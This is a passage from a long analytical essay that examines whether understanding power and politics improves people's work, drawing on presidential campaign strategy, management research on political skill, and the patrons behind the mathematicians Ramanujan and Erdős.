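Campaign managers describe predicting how others will react to their moves, which few business managers mentioned when they explained a price change. After Biden's disastrous debate in June 2024, Trump's team shelved an advertisement attacking him. According to TIME, they feared that it would push Biden out of the race, and Trump wanted to keep him as an opponent. They had to consider what Democrats would do if Biden's position got worse, as well as how voters would react. In the primaries, they had kept weak Republican rivals in the news so that Trump's critics would not unite behind one candidate. Burgess said that every mention by Trump's team kept the campaign of one such rival, Hutchinson, going for about another four days.

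Trump's team also used leverage. Harris wanted a second debate so much that her staff would have accepted a host from Fox News, but Trump could prevent it by refusing to appear.

In 2016 Mook tried to influence what the other side believed. Clinton's campaign had more than 200 staff in Michigan but avoided signaling to Trump's team that it was worried about the state. The campaign was then surprised that Trump didn't try harder there. In the terms used for telephone companies deciding which cities to enter, Mook was at least at level 2, because he was planning around an opponent who was watching him. But keeping a campaign less visible to an opponent may also make it less visible to voters. Clinton narrowly lost Michigan, and Mook said afterward that the campaign should have put more into the states it knew were volatile.

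These stories show that managers reason about opponents, but not that the reasoning works. Biden withdrew less than four weeks after the debate, even though Trump's team had held back its advertisement. Although the team had been researching Harris since May, its pollster compared Biden's withdrawal to hitting a brick wall. If Trump had lost, people might now call the decision to shelve the advertisement timid.

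### The 3/2 rule

Game theorists have worked out how two campaigns should divide their resources if each is trying to beat the other. In a US presidential election, each state has as many electoral votes as it has members of Congress, so larger states have more, and all but two states give all their votes to whoever wins the state. Brams and Davis (1974), in *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning*, calculated that a campaign's spending in each state should be proportional to the state's electoral votes raised to the power 3/2, which favors large states by even more than their electoral votes suggest.

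Suppose one state has 4 electoral votes and another has 16 and four times as many undecided voters. An undecided voter's chance of choosing a candidate equals that candidate's share of the two campaigns' spending in the state. If both spend the same, the chance is 50%. A campaign that outspends its opponent by 1% raises the chance to about 50.25%, whatever the size of the state.

That small shift is more useful in the large state for two reasons. The prize is four times as big. The shift is also about twice as likely to change who wins, because random differences between individual voters tend to cancel out when there are more of them, and the effect grows with the square root of their number. A 1% advantage is therefore worth 4 × 2 = 8 times as much in the large state, and a campaign should be willing to pay eight times as much for it. This is the case when the campaign's total spending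 there is eight times as high. The power 3/2 combines the two effects:

4^(3/2) = 8 and 16^(3/2) = 64, a ratio of 1 to 8.

The large state gets twice as much per electoral vote. Brams and Davis calculate that, across the country, voters in the largest states are up to three times as attractive to campaigns as voters in the smallest.

The rule assumes that the opponent matches the campaign's spending in each state and that the same proportion of voters is undecided everywhere. If the opponent spends differently, following the rule can be a serious mistake. Suppose one state has 16 votes, four others have 4 each, and both campaigns have 96 units of money. One campaign follows the rule, while its opponent abandons a small state and moves that state's money to the large one.

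| State | Electoral votes | Campaign following the rule | Opponent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 16 | 64 | 72 | Opponent wins |
| Abandoned small state | 4 | 8 | 0 | Campaign wins |
| Three other small states | 4 each | 8 each | 8 each | Toss-ups |

In the large state, each undecided voter now has a 53% chance of choosing the opponent. Because there are thousands of these voters, the opponent is almost certain to win the state. The opponent has given up 4 votes to nearly secure 16 of the 32, and now needs only one of the three toss-ups for a majority.

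The trick fails if the first campaign finds out in time. It can then win the abandoned state with a token sum and move the rest of the 8 units to the large state, which becomes a toss-up again, so the opponent has given up 4 votes without gaining an advantage. Brams and Davis describe their solution as stable locally but not globally, meaning it resists small deviations but not large ones like this. A manager who relies on the rule therefore has to watch for an opponent closing offices or canceling advertisements, and a manager who wants to exploit it has to hide those moves. Brams and Davis found that a national popular vote would be less open to this kind of maneuver.

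The 3/2 rule fitted the time candidates spent in each state between 1960 and 1972 quite well, but this may have been partly a coincidence. Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975), in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, objected that larger states tended to have closer races in those elections, so candidates who simply went where the race was close would have appeared to favor large states for their size. After accounting for closeness, Colantoni and colleagues still found some bias toward large states in 1960 and 1968, the two competitive elections. But they could explain this bias without the 3/2 rule if candidates divided their time roughly in proportion to electoral votes, skipped some states entirely, and made new plans as the campaign went on. For instance, a small state whose proportional share was a third of a visit each week might never get a visit.

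In Scientific American's *The Funky Math of the Electoral College*, the statistician Andrew Gelman says the theory of a bias toward large states lacks empirical support. But he agrees that candidates concentrate on swing states, which either party could win.

### Close states and decisive states

*How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (Strömberg, 2008) models both the state and the national race. In this model, a campaign should favor states that are likely to be both very close and decisive in the election. If one candidate is going to win the country easily, a close race in New Hampshire doesn't make the state worth visiting, because its winner won't affect the national result.

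Strömberg (2001), in *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation*, an early draft of the work, gives a simple version of the formula. If *Q* is a state's likelihood of being both close and decisive, then

share of visits to the state = *Q* for that state ÷ the sum of *Q* for all states.

A state that is twice as likely to be both close and decisive gets twice the visits. This version assumes that doubling the days spent in a state always gains the same amount of support, whether from one day to two or from five to ten. The draft's own estimate, which is imprecise, is that the effect of extra days fades more slowly than that, in which case the likeliest states should get an even larger share. Strömberg estimated the likelihoods from how far election results had differed from September forecasts, and checked them by simulating a million outcomes for each election. In September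 2000, the states most often both close and decisive were Florida, Michigan, Pennsylvania, California and Ohio, each in between 2.2% and 3.4% of the simulations.

When one party leads nationally, the best states to visit may be ones where it leads by less, rather than ones where the polls are tied. Suppose the Republicans lead by 60 to 40 nationally. If the Democrats recover enough to make the national election close, they will probably be well ahead in the states that are now tied, and the close contests will be in states where the Republicans now lead by 60 to 40. But opinion in one state can also change by itself, which is a reason to visit the tied states. Strömberg estimates that the best targets are about halfway between, in states where the Republicans lead by 55 to 45.

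Actual campaigns come close to the model's recommendations. The correlation between predicted and actual visits across states was 0.9 in both 2000 and 2004, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model also explains why the favored states change. Strömberg (2024) reports in *The Electoral College* that California and New York received 12% and 10% of candidates' visits in 1976. In 2020 the two states were no longer competitive, so candidates ignored them and concentrated on Florida and Pennsylvania.

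The correlation of 0.9 partly reflects state size, because any sensible candidate spends more time in large states. Predicting visits per electoral vote is a harder test. In the 2001 draft, the correlation between predicted and actual visits per electoral vote was 0.81 for the 2000 election, but only 0.58 for 1992, 0.25 for 1988 and 0.12 for 1996. Strömberg points out that the 1988 and 1996 elections were lopsided, so candidates may have had goals other than winning, or found it harder to tell which states mattered. Managers therefore seem to allocate visits well when the race is close and the targets are fairly obvious, but it is less clear that they do so when the problem is difficult.

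### What a formula or an adviser can supply

In Strömberg's model, a manager can plan against an opponent without knowing much about them. Both campaigns choose the same allocation at equilibrium, so a manager who has good polls and expects the other side to plan well can calculate where the opponent will go. Even a manager who had never heard of game theory could come close to this allocation by visiting large states with close polls. The high correlations are therefore not evidence that managers reason deeply about one another. Similarly, a Texas power company could bid well without such reasoning by looking up what its rivals had done three days earlier.

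The formula covers only part of the job. It assumes a fixed set of candidates, so a manager can't use it to predict whether an attack will drive an opponent out of the race. Nor can a manager use it to work out which consultant is exaggerating or whether an important group of voters will feel insulted. Managers who faced these problems in 2024 had to judge particular people. Even in the part of the job that the formula covers, a manager has to do the same when an opponent unexpectedly abandons a state.

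A manager can also get this judgment from somebody else. In *Shop Talk*, Mark Harris distinguishes strong campaign managers from weak ones, who work under a general consultant who sets the overall plan. Harris preferred this second arrangement. Brandon Hall, who managed Senator Harry Reid's 2010 campaign, avoided it because he thought a manager needs a direct line to the candidate. Since experienced managers have used both arrangements, a campaign seems able to function without a manager who models the opponent, as the division-of-labor hypothesis predicts. But the weak manager still has to manage a budget and keep the candidate's trust, and the consultant has to understand the opponent.

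Candidates sometimes do the strategic thinking themselves. Trump's co-manager Chris LaCivita said that Trump himself told his staff not to go too hard on Biden after the debate. So even the best examples of a campaign's strategic reasoning may not show what its manager understood.

### Why winning is a poor measure of skill

If managers who understand power better won more elections, that would support the advantage hypothesis, but election results are a poor way to test this. One reason is that much of what campaigns do seems to change few minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments that measured whether contact from a campaign changed people's choice of candidate, and found an average effect of zero in general elections. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine more experiments, which greatly increased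 the evidence on personal contact, and again found an average effect of zero.

Some voters may be persuadable even when the average effect is zero. In a summary of the work for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, an organization that canvasses voters, ran experiments early in the campaign to find groups who responded. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters based on polls, experience and intuition would have. A manager's experience was therefore a worse guide than a procedure that somebody with no political instinct could follow. This is evidence that understanding voters helps, but that the manager doesn't have to be the source of that understanding.

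Campaigns can also win by getting their supporters to vote, which the persuasion experiments did not measure. Strömberg cites estimates that the 2012 campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the states they targeted most heavily. But both sides were working in the same states, so much of the effect on the result probably canceled out. This is a general problem with judging managers by results, because the efforts of two excellent opponents may offset each other almost completely, and one of them will still lose.

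Events outside a manager's control can easily affect the result more than any difference in skill. Mook believed Clinton was winning until 11 days before the election, when FBI director James Comey announced that agents had found more emails that might be relevant to an investigation of her. Her numbers then fell sharply. Mook blamed himself for not spending more in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania as insurance, but he also said it was an open question whether more campaigning there would have changed the result. Presidential elections happen only every four years, so there are too few cases to separate good management from luck.

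### A job whose purpose is power

Campaign managers' accounts cover all four things to model: budgets, factions in the party, the opponent's plans, and what their own side could withhold. Of the three jobs, this one gives Carlsmith's claim the strongest support, because a campaign in which nobody understood these things would probably fail quickly. But the understanding can be rough. Sanders's team underestimated its own fundraising by a factor of at least four and still ran a serious campaign.

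But managers need this understanding because they are hired to win political power, so their case tells us little about people with other goals. A campaign manager who stopped trying to win power would no longer be doing the job. A principal investigator who wants to find out how a hormone works needs money and allies only as means, and would have the same goal if they came from somewhere else.

Campaigns are also an unusually pure form of competition. Two companies can both make money in the same city, and a funder can support two laboratories that disagree, but two candidates can't both become president. A company can often do well without predicting its competitors' reactions because it gains from satisfying its customers even when competitors do the same. A campaign's gains may not help it at all if the opponent matches them.

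Managers' models are broader than most executives', but still mostly local, since they concern one contest and end with it. LaCivita said that he worried about what he could control, and that Trump was not one of those things. This shows that he understood the limits of his authority, but he did not need to work out what would happen if he defied Trump. Burgess did seriously disagree with his candidate, and resigned. Managers seek power for someone else, and as Mark Harris points out, they can leave after the election, while the candidate has to live with the result.

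## Managers and employees: does understanding office politics improve the work or the career?

A campaign manager's job is to win, but managers in an ordinary organization may be promoted without doing their jobs especially well, or passed over despite doing them well. If understanding office politics mainly helps people get promoted, it gives Carlsmith's claim little support. Researchers have tried to separate its effect on people's work from its effect on promotion by watching managers at work, by asking employees how skilled they are with people, and in one case by checking what employees knew about who relied on whom.

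### Fast promotion and effective units

In the 1980s Fred Luthans, an American management researcher, led a four-year study of 457 managers in organizations ranging from small businesses to government bureaucracies. Luthans, Hodgetts and Rosenkrantz published the results in *Real Managers* (1988). According to Chalmers's *Successful and Effective Managers* (1991), observers filled in a checklist eight times a day for two weeks, each time during a randomly chosen ten minutes of a working hour. The checklist grouped managers' activities into routine communication, traditional management (such as planning and making decisions), human resource management (such as training and motivating staff), and networking.

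The observers seem to have been consistent. *A Descriptive Model of Managerial Effectiveness* (Luthans, Welsh and Taylor, 1988), which covers 78 of the managers, reports that the observers trained for half a day with role-played scenes. A member of the research team later visited at random times to fill in the same checklist, and the two sets of records met the researchers' standard of 90% agreement.

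The observers counted much more than office politics as networking. They included meeting customers and suppliers, community service, joking, chatting about family and passing on rumors, as well as maneuvering for advantage. A manager could do a lot of networking without a clear idea of who controlled what.

Luthans and colleagues called managers "successful" if they had risen quickly. They divided each manager's level in the organization by the number of years the manager had worked there, so a manager at level 4 scored 0.5 after eight years and 1 after four. A person hired directly into level 4 a year ago would score 4 without being promoted. Luthans defended this by arguing that the organization must have valued the newcomer more than the people it could have promoted instead. "Effective" managers were those whose subordinates were satisfied, felt committed to the organization and thought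 their unit performed well. Subordinates reported all of this in questionnaires, so it measures their opinion of the unit and not its output.

The researchers then calculated how closely each group of activities went with success and with effectiveness among 178 managers.

| Activity | Share of an average manager's activity | Relative contribution to success | Relative contribution to effectiveness |
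|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | 19% | 48% | 12% |
| Routine communication | 29% | 28% | 45% |
| Human resource management | 20% | 11% | 27% |

Traditional management accounts for the rest. The researchers calculated the figures for successful and effective managers by converting squared correlations into shares of a total. A textbook chart on O'Reilly's website instead presents them as the time managers spent on each activity, and the study is often remembered that way. If all four activities together explained a tenth of the differences in how fast managers rose, networking would explain only about a twentieth. The table therefore shows that networking was more closely associated with promotion than the other activities were, but not that successful managers spent half their day on it or that it had a large effect.

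Of the 178 managers, 15 (8.4%) were both successful and effective. If each group was the top third of the sample, which is how Chalmers defined successful managers in her own study, chance alone would put about 20 managers in both. The actual overlap is close to what one would expect if rising fast and running a good unit had little to do with each other, and it is weak evidence that one harms the other.

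Some networking also seems to help the work. Among the 78 managers, those whose subordinates thought the unit produced high quality spent more time with people outside the organization, such as suppliers and consultants, and more time planning and checking performance. Those whose units stood out for quantity spent more time on hiring and motivating staff. Socializing and politicking was not closely linked to either. The networking that went with good work was contact with outsiders, who may provide information or materials the unit needs.

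Attempts to repeat the study elsewhere add little on this point. *What Do Russian Managers Really Do* used the same method with 66 managers in a textile factory and found that they also spent the least time on networking. Chalmers compared six fast-rising managers with five slow-rising ones in a New Zealand government division. The fast risers' subordinates were slightly less likely to say that their manager gave them clear goals. This is consistent with the American result, but it rests on 23 people's answers, and some of them contradicted themselves on other questions.

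### Eighteen statements about oneself

Watching a manager talk in a corridor doesn't show how well the manager understands the conversation. Psychologists have tried to get closer to this by measuring political skill. Most use the Political Skill Inventory, a questionnaire in which employees typically rate how far they agree with 18 statements, such as "I understand people very well", on a seven-point scale. QIC-WD's *Political Skill*, a research summary for child welfare agencies, describes the inventory's four parts: social astuteness (reading people and situations), interpersonal influence (putting people at ease and getting along with them), networking ability (building connections) and apparent sincerity (seeming genuine).

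People who badly misread their colleagues may not know it, so they may rate their own understanding as highly as people who read them well. The questionnaire has no questions about who controls the budget or which directors vote together, and nobody checks the answers against the facts. Confidence could also both raise a person's score and help their career. For years nobody tested how much this mattered for predicting performance. *A multi-source, multi-study investigation of job performance prediction by political skill* (Blickle, Ferris and colleagues, 2011) points out that earlier studies had relied entirely on self-reports.

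They therefore collected ratings of each employee's political skill from several people, and still found that employees rated as more skilled also tended to get better job performance ratings. Other research has found that people's own scores agree fairly well with those their colleagues give them, and that the scores don't simply reflect a wish to look good. The questionnaire evidently measures something that other people notice, but it may be charm. Colleagues can easily tell whether someone is pleasant and well connected, but they are no better able than the researcher to tell whether that person accurately understands who has power.

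Three of the four parts concern what a person does to others or how they come across. Only social astuteness is mainly about understanding, and even that part includes knowing the right thing to say. A person can therefore have a high total score and still understand power poorly.

### Performance, pay and position

*Political Skill and Work Outcomes* (Munyon, Summers and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of many studies and found that people with more political skill tended to be more productive and have more successful careers. Political skill also predicted task performance, or how well people carry out the core duties of their jobs, after controlling for general mental ability and five broad personality traits. QIC-WD describes its links to task performance and career success as moderate. These findings offer some support for the advantage hypothesis.

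However, social astuteness, the part of political skill closest to modeling power, did not predict task performance when Munyon and colleagues tested the four parts separately. Networking ability, interpersonal influence and apparent sincerity all did. People may be poor judges of their own astuteness, in which case we can learn little about astuteness itself from this result. Or being liked and having contacts may be useful whether or not one understands why. Either way, a link between political skill and performance doesn't establish a link between understanding and performance.

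Personal reputation also accounted for part of the effect. A good reputation can help people do their work, because colleagues answer their messages and lend them staff. It can also lead a supervisor to rate ordinary work highly. Ratings and results can diverge. A review by Vinchur and colleagues (1998) found that salespeople with greater verbal ability got better ratings from their supervisors but sold less.

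Employees with more political knowledge and skills tend to earn more. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum post, summarizes a review of more than 200 studies by Ng and colleagues, in which salary had a correlation of 0.29 with political knowledge and skills, the same as with education and slightly higher than with cognitive ability (0.27). A correlation of 0.29 means that political knowledge and skills account for about 8% of the variation in salary, which is enough to be useful to an ambitious employee.

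Contacts seem to matter most here as well. *Career success implications of political skill* (2009) studied 191 employees in many occupations and linked political skill to four of five outcomes, which included pay, promotions and career satisfaction. Networking ability was mainly responsible for these links. In *A Predictive Investigation of Reputation as Mediator of the Political-Skill/Career-Success Relationship*, Blickle, Schneider and colleagues (2011) followed 135 employees for a year and found that political skill predicted their later position and income. Measuring skill before the outcome makes it less likely that success had made people feel skillful, but a year is short and many of the employees were probably already advancing.

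### Jobs that work through people

Comparing types of job is one of the better ways to tell whether political skill improves people's work or only their supervisors' opinions of them. If it improves only opinions, it should help about equally in every job that has a supervisor, but if it improves the work, it should help more in jobs that consist of persuading and directing people.

Bing and colleagues (2011) combined earlier studies to compare occupations with different social requirements. *Political Skill and Manager Performance* (Gansen-Ammann, Meurs and colleagues, 2017) reports that they found a stronger link between political skill and performance in occupations with greater social requirements. The link was also stronger for the interpersonal side of performance than for core tasks. QIC-WD considers the evidence on job type limited because most of the research wasn't designed to test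 whether job type matters.

In *Fit of Political Skill to the Work Context*, Blickle, John and colleagues (2011) tested whether political skill is more closely tied to performance in some jobs than in others. They asked 168 German employees in a wide range of jobs how important ten activities were to their work, including selling, bargaining, leading a group and persuading others. Vocational psychologists call jobs that depend on such activities "enterprising". Their supervisors then rated how good the employees were at the same ten activities. In highly enterprising jobs, the ratings rose with political skill, with a slope of 0.25. In jobs with few such demands, the slope was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

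The null result doesn't directly show whether political skill helps a laboratory technician run better tests, because supervisors rated how well people sold, bargained and led, even in jobs that involved little of this. They also gave each employee an overall rating, which had a correlation of only 0.15 with political skill across all jobs. The difference between job types was also small, explaining an additional 2% of the variance.

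An earlier study suggests that contact with people isn't enough to make political skill useful. *Job demands as a moderator of the political skill‐job performance relationship* (Blickle, Kramer and colleagues, 2009) found that political skill predicted performance better in more enterprising jobs, but not in jobs with more "social" demands, a category that covers helping and teaching. Nurses and teachers deal with people all day, but they usually aren't trying to win something from them. However, the employees rated their own performance, so some of the link could be due to people thinking well of themselves.

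Insurance sales allow a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the employee's work. The second half of *Fit of Political Skill to the Work Context* covers 144 self-employed salespeople at a German insurance company. They filled in the political skill questionnaire, and the company supplied their results two years later. Each figure in the table is the difference in a result, in standard deviations, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in political skill among salespeople of similar age, education and experience. "Status" is the company's grade for sales over up to five years.

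| Result | Political skill overall | Networking ability | Social astuteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales volume | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Income from sales | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Commission rate | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Status | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Political skill explained between 2% and 4% of the differences in results. That is modest, but it can't be due to flattered supervisors giving higher ratings, so it is among the best evidence that political skill improves work and not only how the work is judged. Social astuteness was clearly linked to commission rate and status, which depend on sales over several years, but not to a single year's sales or income. Understanding people may raise sales slowly, by helping to keep customers, or the difference may be chance. Either way, this astuteness concerns customers and has little to do with who holds power inside the insurance company.

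In showroom car sales, by contrast, Blickle, Wendel and Ferris (2010) had found no direct link between political skill and sales. Blickle and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people who walk into a showroom already want a car, while insurance salespeople have to find customers and convince them that they need a policy. This is plausible, but they offered it after seeing both results. Car salespeople also work through people, so the distinction between jobs that do and don't work through people may be too crude to predict where political skill matters.

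Bentley, Treadway and colleagues (2017), in *The Moderating Effect of Employee Political Skill*, studied standardized work at a chain of fast-service restaurants, where employees rotate between fixed tasks and have little room to improvise. Here too, political skill did not correlate with task performance, which supervisors rated three months later. But employees with low political skill performed worse if they thought people at their workplace bullied or mistreated one another, while those with high political skill did not.

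Kapoutsis and colleagues (2011), whose work the insurance study discusses, found that in the United States and Greece, political skill was associated with better performance in workplaces that employees considered less political, but made little difference in more political ones. Perhaps people in very political workplaces distrust anyone who seems smooth, or use their political skill mostly to defend themselves rather than to do their work.

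Even among managers, the benefit depends on the job. Gansen-Ammann and colleagues asked subordinates to rate how well managers led, negotiated and persuaded. In jobs that demanded a lot of these activities, each increase in political skill brought a larger gain than the last, while in jobs that demanded less, the gains leveled off at about average skill. Zettler and Lang, in *Employees' Political Skill and Job Performance*, found that employees with intermediate political skill performed best, both early in their careers and later. Their two samples were not limited to managers, and they measured performance more broadly, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. But together they count against the idea that more political skill always improves the work.

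### Who goes to whom for advice

Unlike these studies, David Krackhardt's *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990) checked whether people's picture of their organization was right. Krackhardt asked employees of a small entrepreneurial firm whom they went to for advice and whom each of their colleagues went to. He could then compare each employee's picture of the advice relationships with what the people involved reported.

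Suppose the engineers in a firm take their problems to an experienced technician. An employee who has noticed this scores higher for accuracy than one who assumes from the organization chart that they all consult the head of engineering. The first employee also knows that anyone who wants the engineers to accept a new procedure should talk to the technician, even though the technician has no formal authority over it.

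Employees who knew more accurately who went to whom for advice had a greater reputation for power among their colleagues. This held after Krackhardt controlled for their formal rank and their own position in the advice and friendship networks, so seniority and connections don't fully explain it. Knowing more accurately who was friends with whom was not linked to a reputation for power, perhaps because it may be less useful than knowing whose judgment people rely on.

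This is the closest thing to a direct measure of modeling power, and it is much better than a self-report questionnaire. It covers only part of what there is to model, since an advice map does not show who controls the money. The map also describes only one small firm, so it would be useless to somebody who moved to another.

The result concerns power, however, not the quality of anyone's work. Krackhardt argued that accurate knowledge is a source of power, but power could also lead to knowledge, because people confide in colleagues they consider powerful. And someone can be powerful in a firm without being especially good at the job. The study covered one small firm at a single point in time, so it can't settle whether knowledge led to power or whether understanding politics improves the work. It does show that people doing similar work in the same building can differ a lot in how well they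 understand the firm's politics, and that those who understand it better tend to have more influence.

### Salespeople, and managers chosen by lottery

Factors other than office politics can also lead firms to promote people who don't manage well. Benson, Li and Shue used sales records from 131 firms and found that star salespeople often made weaker managers. They judged new managers by how their subordinates' sales changed, which is a better measure than the opinions of subordinates or supervisors.

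Their finding complicates the idea that people rise by playing politics, because the firms rewarded measurable results and still chose the wrong managers. The finding also suggests that influence over one kind of person may not transfer to another. Someone who is excellent at getting customers to sign may be no good at helping eight other salespeople do it. But Benson, Li and Shue did not measure political skill, so the best sellers may have owed their sales to hard work or a good territory, and had no particular skill at influencing people to transfer.

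Records from real firms can't fully isolate a manager's effect, because firms choose their managers and decide which teams they get. Weidmann and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, an experiment that randomly assigned managers to several teams in turn. They predicted each team's output from its members' previously measured skill at the tasks, and defined good managers as those whose teams repeatedly beat the prediction. Having a good manager mattered about twice as much to a team's output as having a good worker.

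People who put themselves forward for the manager's role did worse than people who got it by lottery, partly because the volunteers were overconfident, especially about their social skills. This is a serious concern for the Political Skill Inventory, on which people rate themselves, since those most eager to lead may also be the ones who most overrate how well they understand others. Letting eager candidates compete for posts can also produce worse managers than choosing at random.

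Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted who would manage well in the experiment. So did skill in economic decision making, which includes putting limited resources where they will do the most good. Age, gender and ethnicity did not. Deciding who should do which task is a form of reasoning about resources, so the experiment gives some support to the view that managers need to model at least that part of their situation. But these managers led small teams and had no budget to defend, no rival department and no boss to keep happy. The experiment therefore can't show how well managers with the same abilities would do in an organization with office politics.

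### Needed for promotion, or for the work?

Political skill helps people get ahead in most of the studies, but it isn't a requirement. Shang, Chen and Li (2026), in *Employee political skill, leader-member exchange, and promotability*, matched 200 Chinese employees with their supervisors. The correlation between employees' political skill and supervisors' ratings of their promotability was only 0.10, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Task performance correlated with promotability at 0.69, though this figure is probably inflated because the supervisor rated both. Political skill went with a better relationship with the supervisor mainly among employees who already performed well, which suggests that these supervisors wanted competence first.

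The same study found a correlation of 0.03 between political skill and task performance. Together with the null results from restaurants and car showrooms, this makes it hard to argue that employees in general need political skill to do their work. The case is stronger for people who have to find customers, bargain or lead, and the insurance results show a small but real effect on what they produce. Their jobs also most resemble the open-ended work Carlsmith has in mind. Political skill seems to help people do such work, and to help their careers in a somewhat wider range of jobs.

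The questionnaires can't show whether anyone can do such work with no political understanding at all, because hardly anyone who answered them claimed to have none. In the German study of mixed occupations, the average score was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and an employee one standard deviation below average still scored about 4, the middle of the scale. So the people these studies describe as having low political skill rate themselves as moderately good with people. If the work requires only a minimum of political understanding, nearly all of these employees could have had it.

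A better test would combine Krackhardt's method with Weidmann's. Researchers could measure how accurately managers know who relies on whom and who controls what, assign those managers at random to real departments, and compare what the departments produce. So far, the evidence that understanding power improves a manager's work comes mostly from measures of charm and contacts. The one study that measured the understanding itself linked it to a reputation for power.

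## Ramanujan, Erdős and Perelman: mathematicians who left resources and politics to others

Three mathematicians seem to offer a better test of whether people can do excellent work with no political understanding, which surveys of employees can't show. Srinivasa Ramanujan was a poor clerk in Madras who filled notebooks with new theorems. Paul Erdős spent most of his life as other mathematicians' guest. Grigory Perelman solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics and refused a million dollars for it. All three had help from people who dealt with money and politics, which the mathematicians themselves have a reputation for ignoring. Ramanujan and Perelman also understood more about power than that reputation suggests.

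### Ramanujan's search for a patron

Ramanujan lost his college scholarship after neglecting every subject except mathematics. He married in 1909 and needed an income. Over the next few years, he and his supporters asked one person after another for help. The table draws on MacTutor's *Srinivasa Aiyangar Ramanujan*, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy's obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, and the recollections of Hardy's colleague E. H. Neville in *From Obscurity to Fame*.

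| When | Who asked | Whom they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Ramanujan, with a lecturer's note | R. Ramachandra Rao, a district official | Rao paid his expenses for a time |
| 1912 | Ramanujan, with a professor's reference | Madras Port Trust | A job as a clerk |
| November 1912 | An engineering professor in Madras | M. J. M. Hill in London | Encouragement, but Hill misunderstood some results |
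| By January 1913 | Ramanujan | H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson in England | No reply |
| January 1913 | Ramanujan | Hardy | Strong interest and a request for proofs |
| February 1913 | Gilbert Walker, head of India's Meteorological Department | University of Madras | £60 a year for two years |
| January 1914 | Neville and Richard Littlehailes, a professor in Madras | University of Madras | A £250 scholarship to go to Cambridge |

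Ramanujan chose well when he wrote to Hardy. He had read in one of Hardy's booklets that nobody had found an exact expression for the number of primes below a given number, and he told Hardy that he had a very close one. He mentioned his salary of £20 a year and asked for help with publishing if Hardy thought the theorems had any value. Neville remarks that Ramanujan had chosen Hardy, although Hardy sometimes called Ramanujan his discovery.

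Six weeks later Ramanujan wrote to Hardy that he was half starving and that a sympathetic letter from Hardy would help him get a scholarship from the university or the government. The request shows that Ramanujan understood power in his own city. He knew who had money in Madras, and he expected a Cambridge mathematician's opinion to influence them. He was right, as *G.T. Walker to Dewsbury*, a note from the Chennai institute IMSc, lists Hardy's first reply among the things that led Walker to approach the university. In *Gilbert T. Walker to Francis Dewsbury* (1913), Walker compared Ramanujan's originality with that of a Cambridge fellow, though the two had never met. The resulting grant was three times Ramanujan's pay as a clerk.

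Some of this understanding came from other people. Seshu Aiyar, a lecturer, suggested that Ramanujan write to Hardy, and Hardy believed that friends had helped Ramanujan word the letter.

Ramanujan cared much less about protecting his ideas than about getting support. When Hardy tried to reassure him that nobody would steal his methods, Ramanujan (1913) replied in *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* that he was "a little pained" and that in eight years he had found no one to appreciate his method. In the same letter he wondered why Hardy had written nothing about his "personal question", probably the request for help with a scholarship.

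Ramanujan doesn't seem to have been naive about colonial rule either. According to Neville, he had never let his notebook out of his hands, because no Indian could understand it and he trusted no Englishman with it. He distrusted the English in Madras because they were part of the government. Neville was a visitor with no role in that government, and after three meetings Ramanujan offered to let him take the notebook away.

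Hardy gives Neville most of the credit for arranging Ramanujan's journey to England. When Neville wrote that somebody must find the money, Hardy told him to be careful what he promised and forwarded a memorandum in which the India Office was wary of untaught geniuses. Littlehailes introduced Neville to everyone with influence in the University of Madras and the administration. He made the formal request for a scholarship in *Littlehailes to Dewsbury* (1914), and the university created it within a week. Hardy helped mainly afterward, when he worked with Ramanujan for years, joined in proposing him for the Royal Society, and urged Madras to support him permanently. According to IMSc's *Hardy*, the university then granted Ramanujan £250 a year for five years from 1919.

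To do his work, Ramanujan needed colleagues as well as food, paper and free time. He had never heard of Cauchy's theorem, a basic result about functions of complex numbers, and his early work on primes was wrong because he didn't know that field. A patron who supplied only an income would not have corrected these mistakes.

### Erdős and his accountant

Erdős, who died in 1996, left far more to other people. Nautilus' *Cash for Math* (2017) describes him as staying with other mathematicians for nearly his entire life. He never had a checking account. Ronald Graham, a mathematician at Bell Labs, managed his money and correspondence. Numberphile's *The Mathematical Showman* calls Graham a kind of business manager who handled worldly matters that hardly concerned Erdős.

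Part of Graham's job was to keep track of Erdős's prize money, Lipton (2020) recalls in *Ron Graham, 1935–2020*. Erdős offered small sums for the solutions to hundreds of problems. In *The $25 problem*, Lee describes an elderly Erdős writing a problem on a chalkboard during a conference break, with "$25" beside it, while the audience hurried to copy it down. Lee says the money was never the point, because solving an Erdős problem was an honor. But the money did matter to some people, including Endre Szemerédi, who won $1,000 in 1974 and said he could certainly use it.

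These prizes gave Erdős some leverage, since a small sum and his reputation could get talented people to work on a question he cared about. He was less careful about what he could afford, and offered $10,000 for a result about the gaps between primes, which he admitted at the time was perhaps a bit rash. When five mathematicians earned the prize years after his death, Graham contributed $5,000 of his own money.

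Erdős's career fits the division-of-labor hypothesis well. He and the English mathematician Harold Davenport once sat together at Trinity College, Cambridge, for over an hour without speaking, until Davenport announced that the answer was one and not zero. Work like that requires a place to sit and a colleague, which Erdős's hosts could provide. He had so many hosts that he didn't depend on any one of them.

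It is hard to tell how much Erdős understood about power, because the stories about him come from friends and describe what he didn't bother with. He lived as a guest for decades, and may well have known a great deal about who would welcome him and for how long.

### Perelman and the profession he left

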